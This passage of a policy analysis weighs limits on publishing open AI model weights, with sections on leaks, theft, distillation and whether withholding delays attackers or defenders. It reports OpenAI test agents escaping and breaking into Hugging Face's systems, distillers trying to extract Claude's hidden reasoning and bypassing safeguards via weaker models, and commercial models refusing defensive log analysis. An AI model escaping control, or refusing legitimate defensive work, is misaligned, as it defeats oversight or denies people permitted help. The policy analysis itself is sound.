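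They also concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. In response, they propose tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for products a company can recall, but thousands of people could already have copies of a model's weights by the time a serious harm is first demonstrated.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, favours open models but still regulates them. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption may not cover every open-weight model, because a licence that charges some users might not count as free.

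The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that much computing, so a strong open model can fall below the threshold. The European Commission may still designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. It can also order a dangerous model off the European market, but the order would not cover copies elsewhere.

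Europe also wants to depend less on foreign technology. Open weights help only partly, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. The main European alternative comes from the French company Mistral. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or public model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. The newest of the six dates from February 2025, even though European governments talked a great deal about AI independence over the following year.

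A limit on the most dangerous releases might therefore do the EU little harm at first. If American and Chinese companies withheld their best weights, Mistral would face weaker competition among open models. The EU would have to resist letting a European company release comparable weights instead.

### States without frontier developers

Open weights give most other states access to AI that they could not afford to develop. Uganda's Sunflower, a multilingual model, is built on the Chinese model Qwen 3, but its developer used Google's Gemma for newer work. Munga explains that Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run, and could work on phones. They could also learn speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch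 if Americans offered something better.

Singapore's Qwen-based model serves a similar purpose. It belongs to SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, as the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal reports.

Open weights offer governments control as well as a lower price. A hospital or ministry that runs its own copy of a model can keep its records in the country, and nobody else can switch the copy off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that demand for control over AI, once a niche concern, has become a priority for many countries. Suppliers encourage this demand. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an employee of Reflection, which develops open models, warns that three providers handle about 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces.

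The fear of losing access is reasonable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it trusted, and the American government then tried to control access. In August 2026, the White House showed companies a voluntary testing framework under which "trusted partners" will get advanced models early. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as one.

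But a downloaded model brings less independence than its supporters often suggest. Its owner still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and may get the chips and engineers from abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications, since the free model leads customers to pay for the technology around it. A country that needs foreign cloud computing to run Kimi K3 can lose access to that computing, even though nobody can revoke the weights.

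### Why a release ban can look like exclusion

If the United States and China agreed not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger, their own companies would still train such models, use them and sell access. A state without such companies would lose the right to download them and would have had no say in the decision. If it had been using open models to keep data in the country or to avoid depending on a superpower, it would be worse off, while the two superpowers would keep their advantage.

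Nuclear diplomacy has a similar problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and required every other member to have none, which India has always called discriminatory. In return, the treaty offered access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament, whereas a bare ban on publishing weights would offer nothing comparable.

Parts of Xi's speech in Shanghai would serve opponents of a release ban well, though he did not mention one. He called on countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General spoke at the same ceremony. In the summary given by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), they held that all countries should share and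 govern AI. A host government's summary of its guests' speeches is weak evidence of what they think, though states in their position would naturally make this demand.

A narrow agreement could work for some years without these states' consent, because they have no dangerous weights to publish. Their consent would matter later, because some of them will be able to produce such weights as training gets cheaper. Rules on how people use models already in circulation would need their police and regulators from the start. A government that felt cheated by the first agreement would have less reason to join a wider one, and might welcome a developer that defied the ban. Bernauer and colleagues found that offers of assistance raised participation in treaties, which suggests that the developer states should offer compensation early.

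China has particular reason to worry about such resentment because it has told WAICO's members that it will share AI with them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) predicts that limits on foreign downloads would make Chinese models less attractive. China could more easily defend a limit that the members had helped write.

### How promotion gets in the way of limits

Competition for users makes each government reluctant to limit open weights first. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost. If China stopped publishing open models, American ones could take many of its users, and Chinese models could do the same if the United States stopped. A joint limit would remove each country's fear of losing users to the other. But Munga observes that when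 Presidents Trump and Xi met in September and November 2026, their talks on AI dealt mainly with the frontier and not with whose models the world uses.

Businesses that depend on open models are a second obstacle. The signatories of the July letter include chipmakers, cloud companies, investors and start-ups that build on other people's weights. Many would lose money under a strict limit, whereas the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would be spread over everyone. Aqib Zakaria, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, notes that Chinese developers want to earn what they can from a model before they have to replace it, so even a week's delay for testing costs them revenue.

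Legal exemptions then protect these interests. The voluntary American testing framework, for example, covers only closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, people briefed on it told Axios. The government can review these models for 30 days before release, and even the developer's employees have limited access during that time. The text also states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

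The exemption also leaves out the models that worry Washington most. Fortune (2026) points to releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It also reports that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), limits on the use of Chinese models are part of a separate dispute about access and government purchasing.

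This policy could change. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that on the day officials presented the framework, they told companies they were considering extending it to open models. A White House official had hinted at further action on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. None of these measures would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model.

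### Openness and control together

Xi's speech is the best-known evidence that promotion and limits can coexist. The first of its four main points was the call for open source, and the second was that AI must stay "under human control", with laws, monitoring and emergency plans to prevent misuse. Near the end, Xi also called for better measures against loss of control.

Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, thinks that people who heard only the first point misread the speech. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) connects the pairing with an older official formula in which development and security depend on each other. A Chinese regulation on generative AI requires the state to give both equal emphasis. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national plan, written before large language models existed. In Webster's reading, the Chinese government supports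 open models but has not decided what limits to set.

Webster considers what might lead China to restrict open models. A revolt by dissidents using such models seems unlikely, because the state already watches the platforms on which they would have to organise. Cyberattacks on China are more plausible, but China is already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, and a model adds to the danger only if someone has the expertise and computing power to use it. A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might alarm leaders more. Officials may also expect the Americans, who are some months ahead, to encounter any new danger first, leaving China time to block a release. Even then, Webster thinks Beijing might require better safeguards instead of stopping publication.

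In mid-August, Webster asked what would happen if a Chinese open model became as capable as Mythos. About two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and the government did not prevent it. October's draft export catalogue would still license most new weights automatically. If Beijing has a limit on the hacking ability of open models, it is therefore probably higher than many foreign observers had assumed.

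Another explanation is that officials did not know what the model could do. Zakaria doubts that Chinese regulators test models for hacking or biological skills before release. A colleague, Irene Zhang, thinks the regulators are in close contact with developers and have some idea of what the models can do. Both agree that formal checks are limited. A speech about control means little without a way to identify a dangerous model before its release. The podcast's host recalls that Xi gave a similarly welcoming speech about trade at Davos in 2017, shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea.

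In July 2026, APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies that includes China and the United States, encouraged its members to support open-source models with "strong security assurance" (APEC, 2026). The statement is vague and non-binding, but it shows that the two governments can accept wording that attaches a condition to support for open models. The EU's AI Act and DeepSeek's release policy combine openness and security more concretely.

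### Bargains that might reconcile the two

Özcan and colleagues propose rigorously assessing each model's risk to decide how open it should be. In an international version, developers could publish the weights of any model below an agreed danger threshold. For models above it, they would keep the weights private and offer supervised access through a host that checks users' identities and filters their requests. The table shows how well this would serve the interests that lead governments to promote open weights.

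| What governments want | From open models below the threshold | From supervised access above it |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Free weights, though running them costs money | Possible if developer states subsidise the price |
| Models for local languages and needs | Full freedom to adapt | Fine-tuning under the host's supervision |
| Privacy | Data can stay on the user's machines | Data can stay in the country if the host has a local data centre, but the host may need to inspect requests |
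| Protection from a cut-off | Strong, once downloaded | Weak unless several hosts guarantee service |
| Work for China's chipmakers | Full access to the weights | Private licences for approved chipmakers |
| Influence abroad | Continues | Continues through hosting and assistance |

The bargain is attractive because much of what poorer states want is already below any plausible threshold. Sunflower did not need the best model, and its developer moved to smaller ones. Few public bodies could afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves.

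It could also suit the companies. Webster reports that Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of its Qwen 3.8 "Max" models but, like Moonshot AI before it, sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that host them. A developer that already earns money from licensed hosts would lose less by sharing a model's weights only with those hosts.

Protection from a cut-off is the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. One remedy would be to place the weights with hosts in several countries, under contracts that let them refuse service only for listed kinds of misuse. A government that quarrelled with Washington could then buy access in Brazil or India. But each host is another place from which someone could steal the weights, so the parties would have to choose between reassuring users and protecting the model.

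The burden on poorer states could also grow over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier at the start of December 2026. If every better model turned out to be above the threshold, the best open model would be about 27 months behind two years later, and states that relied on open weights would have good reason to complain.

This depends on whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. If filtering biological texts from the training data works in large models, developers could keep publishing better models for schools, farms and hospitals without publishing help with weapons. Hacking is harder to separate, because a model that learns to write good software also learns much of what it needs to attack software. These states would therefore find a threshold for biological weapons easier to accept than one for hacking. The parties could raise a hacking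 threshold as the flaws that a model can exploit are fixed.

States without developers will also care about who sets the threshold. If the United States and China set it alone, others may suspect that it protects American and Chinese companies' sales. The two countries could instead publish the tests, let scientists from other states take part, and require a new decision every year to keep a model closed. WAICO could organise this for its members, but the United States is not a founder, so an agreement would probably need a body that both countries accept. The developer states would have to give that body real influence over the threshold, including the power to open models that those states would rather keep closed.

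## What if weights leak, are stolen or are imitated?

An agreement to keep dangerous models closed works only if developers can keep control of them. A closed model can spread against its developer's wishes if someone authorized to have the weights leaks them, or if an intruder or employee steals them. A competitor can also imitate the model without having its weights, by querying the developer's paid service and training another model on the answers.

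### Leaks by people with permission

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reported that applicants had to agree to a noncommercial licence and that Meta approved them case by case. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others, so no website has to host it.

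Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Runaway LLaMA*. Those requests could not remove the copies on private computers sharing the torrent. One user proposed adding the download link to Meta's GitHub page.

In January 2024, an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it (VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). Miqu was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Early testers found that it equalled or beat Mistral's best open model on most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

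The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak but cannot stop one. Mistral does not seem to have pressed hard to have the copy taken down. The model's Hugging Face page was still online in May 2024, and one user wrote in a discussion there, titled *Ethical issue(s)*, that the company seemed not to care.

Both models are weak by current standards, so the two leaks are better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm a leak can do. If developer states placed dangerous models with trusted hosts abroad, each host's staff could leak the weights, as the employee of Mistral's customer did.

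### Thieves who publish and thieves who keep quiet

Theft is harder to study because a competent thief would try to keep it secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for a related offence, stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

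Publishing stolen weights has the same effect as a developer releasing them. In the earlier example of a joint limit of 50, openly available capability would jump to 100 if a thief published the best American model.

A thief who keeps the weights secret adds only one capable actor, but the other states may not notice. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep stolen weights secret, since publishing them would alert the victim and give the model to the agency's rivals. The members might then believe that their agreement was working. The weights might not stay secret, because someone else could steal them from the thief.

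Publishing a model's weights is more dangerous than a secret theft if the concern is misuse by small groups. Secret theft matters more for loss of control, because it would give a frontier system to build on to a state that could not have trained the model itself.

### What it takes to protect weights

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop. The table's last column is an inference from what each attacker would probably want.

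| Level | Attackers it should stop | Likely use of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Publication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sale |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sale or extortion; publication by some insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Secret use |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | Secret use |

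The basic measures for protecting weights are to keep few copies, give few people access to them, watch for misconduct by staff and have outsiders test the defences. Some companies were still not limiting copies at the time of *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, and expected companies to move the weights entirely into data centres.

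When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it publicly committed to new protections that should stop criminal hackers, but excluded states that specifically targeted the company. This level of protection corresponds roughly to SL3.

SL5 is much harder to reach, because the attacker may have state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Open models such as GLM-5.3, which can already build complete attacks, could therefore make closed weights easier to steal.

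If the table's last column is right, the security an agreement needs depends on its purpose. SL3 would stop many of the people likely to publish stolen weights, so it may be enough for an agreement aimed mainly at terrorists and criminals. An agreement meant to stop other states from acquiring a frontier system needs SL5.

Even perfect protection of weights would not protect what staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a short conversation. Stealing a method does not provide a finished model, but it makes training one cheaper.

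### Imitation through a paid service

Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and DeepSeek did so openly with R1. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its closed model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers who ran large networks of false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic says it counted.

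| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

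The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and the companies saved Claude's answers for training. Moonshot AI allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained confidential material, including surveillance data from a user who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military.

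Other American organizations have made similar accusations. CyberScoop reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory in September alleging systematic extraction since 2024. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

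### How the accused replied

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when China's Global Times covered an earlier version of the charge in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

In July, Moonshot AI employee Randy Xian responded to the White House's claim that Kimi K3 had copied Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Xian wrote sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation reckless and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

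The timing is good evidence that Fable was not the main source of K3's abilities, but it is consistent with Anthropic's later account, in which Moonshot AI mostly collected answers from the older Opus models and had been doing so since before February.

In September, China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the ministry's first reply, notes that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that it was common in both countries.

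The September report is specific about dates, accounts and methods, and the government advisory supports its general picture. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders cannot check the account records the report relies on. The evidence that large-scale collection took place is fairly strong. It is much less clear how much that collection explains the quality of the resulting models.

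### How much ability does distillation transfer?

DeepSeek's work on R1 includes a rare controlled comparison of distillation and direct reinforcement learning, using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0 percent on the high-school mathematics competition. Fine-tuning it instead on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek had produced with R1, brought it to 72.6 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. Distillation thus transferred most of R1's skill to a model with about a twentieth as many weights, though on a test that suited the method.

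By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than three times DeepSeek's whole set of examples. The comparison overstates what the imitators obtained, because DeepSeek could read R1's full reasoning, while Claude gives users only a summary. Several of the campaigns therefore tried to make Claude reveal the rest.

There are also reasons to doubt that distillation explains China's progress. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If copied answers were enough, the commentator says, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its outputs, and nobody has. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much distillation helps and that the gain depends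 on the copying company's skill.

These views are compatible. Distillation seems to work well for a developer that already has a strong base model and wants skills the teacher model has. It helps much less if the developer lacks a strong base model, and on its own it is unlikely to produce a model better than the teacher.

Dangerous abilities matter most for an agreement. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's filters explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If so, filtering a model's answers offers some protection. But Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

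GLM-5.3 suggests that filters help but that a determined company can get around them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wrote hacking puzzles and first tried to collect Fable's solutions. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, it switched to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged to be weaker. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil that model. Withholding a model therefore does not stop others from imitating its abilities if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

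### Security as a duty of every developer state

A release ban makes closed weights more valuable to a thief. With open models about three months behind, someone who stole the best closed model in December 2026 would have been only that far ahead of everyone else. Under a joint American and Chinese ban, the same theft could eventually give a lead of 12 to 24 months, the range assumed earlier. Protection that is adequate today might then be too weak.

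One poorly guarded company can keep the risk of theft high even if the others are careful. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies hold equally dangerous weights. Four each have a 1 percent chance per year of having them stolen, and the fifth has a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 23 percent. Making the four careful companies perfectly secure would lower it only to 20 percent, while bringing the fifth up to their current standard would lower it to 5 percent.

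A release agreement therefore needs a security obligation in every developer state, and any state that joins later must meet it before its companies train dangerous models. This adds to members' duties without increasing the number of states the agreement needs. It would be expensive, and checking compliance would be awkward, because an inspector who learns how a rival protects its weights also learns how to steal them. The parties could agree on a published standard and let each government audit its own companies, with neutral experts reviewing the audit method instead of inspecting the buildings. That would be weaker than direct inspection, but states are more likely to accept it.

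Distillation calls for different duties. Developers would have to check who their customers are, look for bulk collection of model outputs and warn one another about false accounts. The rules would have to cover every company that sells access to a model with the dangerous ability, since an imitator can choose the least protected one. They would also limit what developer states can offer other states, because cheap hosted access is the most obvious compensation for a release ban and is also what imitators use to copy a model.

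Washington and Beijing are not close to agreeing on such rules. Just Security proposes that the United States first restrict exports to the accused companies, then move in stages to blocking their assets. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if that happens, but also says it is willing to discuss the matter. Just Security would exempt talks on AI safety from the first stage, so the two countries could at least still discuss a release agreement.

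### Removing leaked copies

The parties could also promise to remove leaked weights and refuse to host them. A few states would be enough to cover the best-known websites, because GitHub and Hugging Face are American companies and Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large Chinese equivalent. Adding the European Union and other countries with major hosting companies would make it harder to post a leaked model publicly somewhere else.

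In the first hours after a leak, speed would matter more than the number of states in the agreement. Kimi K3's files take about 35 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, so a website that removed such a model within a day would interrupt most private users' downloads. A data centre with a connection a hundred times as fast needs about 21 minutes, so the people best able to run a very large model are also the most likely to have a copy before anyone can act.

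Websites would also need a way to recognise the model. A file's digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies. It changes if someone compresses or fine-tunes the weights, and the Mistral model was already compressed when it leaked. Websites would therefore have to test suspicious uploads or look for a watermark that survives such changes. The duty should not depend on copyright, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights.

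Removing the torrents and private copies would require every state to take part, and even then some hard drives would be missed. A removal duty among perhaps a dozen states would keep leaked weights away from casual users and reputable companies, but it would do little against a group that already knew what it was looking for. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model as well as to store it, but that raises the wider question of what hosts everywhere should have to do.

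The parties would also have to tell one another when weights are leaked or stolen. A company may want to hide a theft from its customers, and a government may not want a rival to know that its defences failed. Chinese officials' proposal to treat leaks of AI technology as a national security offence could make staff even less willing to report a mistake. An agreement could reduce that reluctance by treating a promptly reported theft as an accident and a concealed one as a violation. Other states would then have some warning before the stolen model became public, and could use the time to fix the systems it could attack.

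## Does withholding weights delay attackers or defenders?

An intelligence agency that cannot download a model may be able to steal it, distil it or buy access through a reseller. A hospital's IT department usually has none of these options. If dangerous attackers can get a similar model anyway and defenders cannot, limiting releases may delay defenders more than attackers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the intrusion, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records away from outside companies. The incident shows that controls on access can hinder defenders responding to an attack, although it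 is a single case and a ban on stronger models could have left GLM-5.2 available.

### Who finds a substitute first?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns the objection into a mathematical model. In the model, a developer decides whether to withhold an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute by any route, including theft, distillation and another company's release. Defenders, who are spread across many organisations, will look for one too. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and mostly use what they can get easily.

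Each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, as in the earlier comparison of routes. If its rate is λ per year, the probability that it has one after t years is:

**P = 1 − e^(−λt)**

Publishing the weights at the start would have raised that probability to 100 percent, so release adds the remainder, e^(−λt). Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders have a substitute, so release adds 39 percentage points to the attackers' access and 50 to the defenders'. For opportunists with no other route to access, it adds nearly 100.

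| Time after the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79 points | 84 points | Nearly 100 points |
| 1 year | 39 points | 50 points | Nearly 100 points |
| 2 years | 15 points | 25 points | Nearly 100 points |
| 3 years | 6 points | 12 points | Nearly 100 points |

Commey also adds up access over all future years, counting later years less. With the paper's discount rate of 0.35, a group gets λ/(λ + 0.35) of the value of having the model from the start. This is 73 percent for the sophisticated attackers and 67 percent for the defenders. Withholding gives these attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

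Sophisticated attackers may not gain access faster than defenders. If defenders gained access at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at only 0.2, releasing the weights would raise attackers' access after a year by 82 percentage points and defenders' by 22. A developer could create this difference in rates by giving many defenders access to the closed model and protecting its weights well.

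### Why faster attackers do not settle the question

The percentages measure who has access but not what they do with it, and a model may be more useful to one side. At the baseline rates, release adds more to defenders after a year only if the model is at least 78 percent as useful to them as to sophisticated attackers. A model that finds software flaws might meet that condition, but one that gives step-by-step help with making a biological weapon almost certainly would not, because few defenders need that help.

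The calculation must also include the opportunists. Commey compares four policies by their benefits minus their harms, including a one-time harm from publishing something that nobody can withdraw. In the next table, a score closer to zero is better. The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
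| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate publication with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some combinations of assumptions, but the share of combinations in which a policy is best is not the probability that it is best. In Commey's analysis, developer-only access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations when the range of assumptions is narrowed and in 32.3 percent when it is widened. The ranking depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. Developer-only access is best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse is low and in 38.2 percent when it is high. Its share falls from 25.3 percent when sophisticated attackers' speed is in the slowest quarter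 of the range to 12.9 percent when it is in the fastest.

Two assumptions probably make publishing weights with safeguards look better than it is. The first is that safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse in the baseline, even though experts can remove them. Tse and colleagues warn that one skilled team can publish a copy without the safeguards, and the deterrent would then fade. The second is the size of the penalty for irreversibility, which Commey chose. Anyone who thinks a release could lead to a pandemic would choose a much larger penalty, and it would outweigh almost everything else.

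### Would a ban push use out of sight?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, raises a broader objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI in less visible places. Some will turn to unapproved tools, others to suppliers outside Western regulation, and poorer countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics chips that AI needs.

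Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up. The paper also cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people evade controls on AI, but they are only indirect evidence about a release ban, because the smugglers wanted hardware and the employees were using tools that were already available. If a ban covered every capable developer, people looking for an open model would find only older models or leaked copies. If one developer kept publishing, they could switch to its models, so Gomes's argument is stronger against a partial ban than a complete one.

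The comparison with encryption supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because software is easy to copy. But programmers in many countries could write encryption software, whereas few organisations can yet train a frontier model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. Gomes would rather keep weights open and build the controls into AI chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs and lose some functions if they missed regular compliance checks. Older chips would keep working for years with few or no such controls. Gomes also considers combining restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, and expects this to keep more AI use where auditors can see it. A ban on releasing weights could include such services.

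### Judging a model by what is already available

Developers who publish weights often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. Withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. Wallace and colleagues relied more on this comparison for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Tse and colleagues propose scaling checks in a similar way, with outside audits for an open model that surpasses the closed frontier and much lighter checks for a model well below it.

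A release's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models now available. Because the second baseline rises as more dangerous models are released, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if a rule allows each open model to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, then after ten releases the newest model can be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.

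DeepSeek's lowest tier has a moving baseline of this sort. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies also let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could go further and include in the baseline models they expect competitors to release, with each company behaving recklessly because it thinks the others will.

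A risk baseline that moves with each new release is most misleading for open weights, because a mistaken release stays in the baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparing a new open release with earlier ones, calling this a "slippery slope".

An agreement among developer states would change the baseline. Commey's model can be used to calculate the change if the baseline rates are taken to cover every route to access except publication by other developers. The middle column below adds publication by other developers at two releases a year, the rate assumed in the earlier comparison of routes. Both columns show how much one developer's release adds to access after a year.

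| Group | If other developers keep publishing | If no other developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 5 points | 39 points |
| Defenders | 7 points | 50 points |
| Opportunists | 14 points | Nearly 100 points |

A developer acting alone can truthfully argue that its release adds little. If every developer makes the same argument, they all publish and opportunistic attackers get the model. The strongest reason for a joint ban is that it could keep the model from these attackers for much longer, even if spies and criminal syndicates find ways around it. If a non-party then published an equivalent model, members that kept withholding their weights would protect very little and still hinder defenders somewhat.

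### A head start for defenders

A developer can also let defenders use a model before the public gets it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access and gives the example of vetted researchers who use an AI agent to find flaws in open-source software before the agent is released more widely. The head start helps only if defenders put protections in place before the model is published and before attackers find a substitute.

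Commey derives the chance of that. If defenders complete the work at rate μ, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the period of early access lasts τ years, it is:

**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

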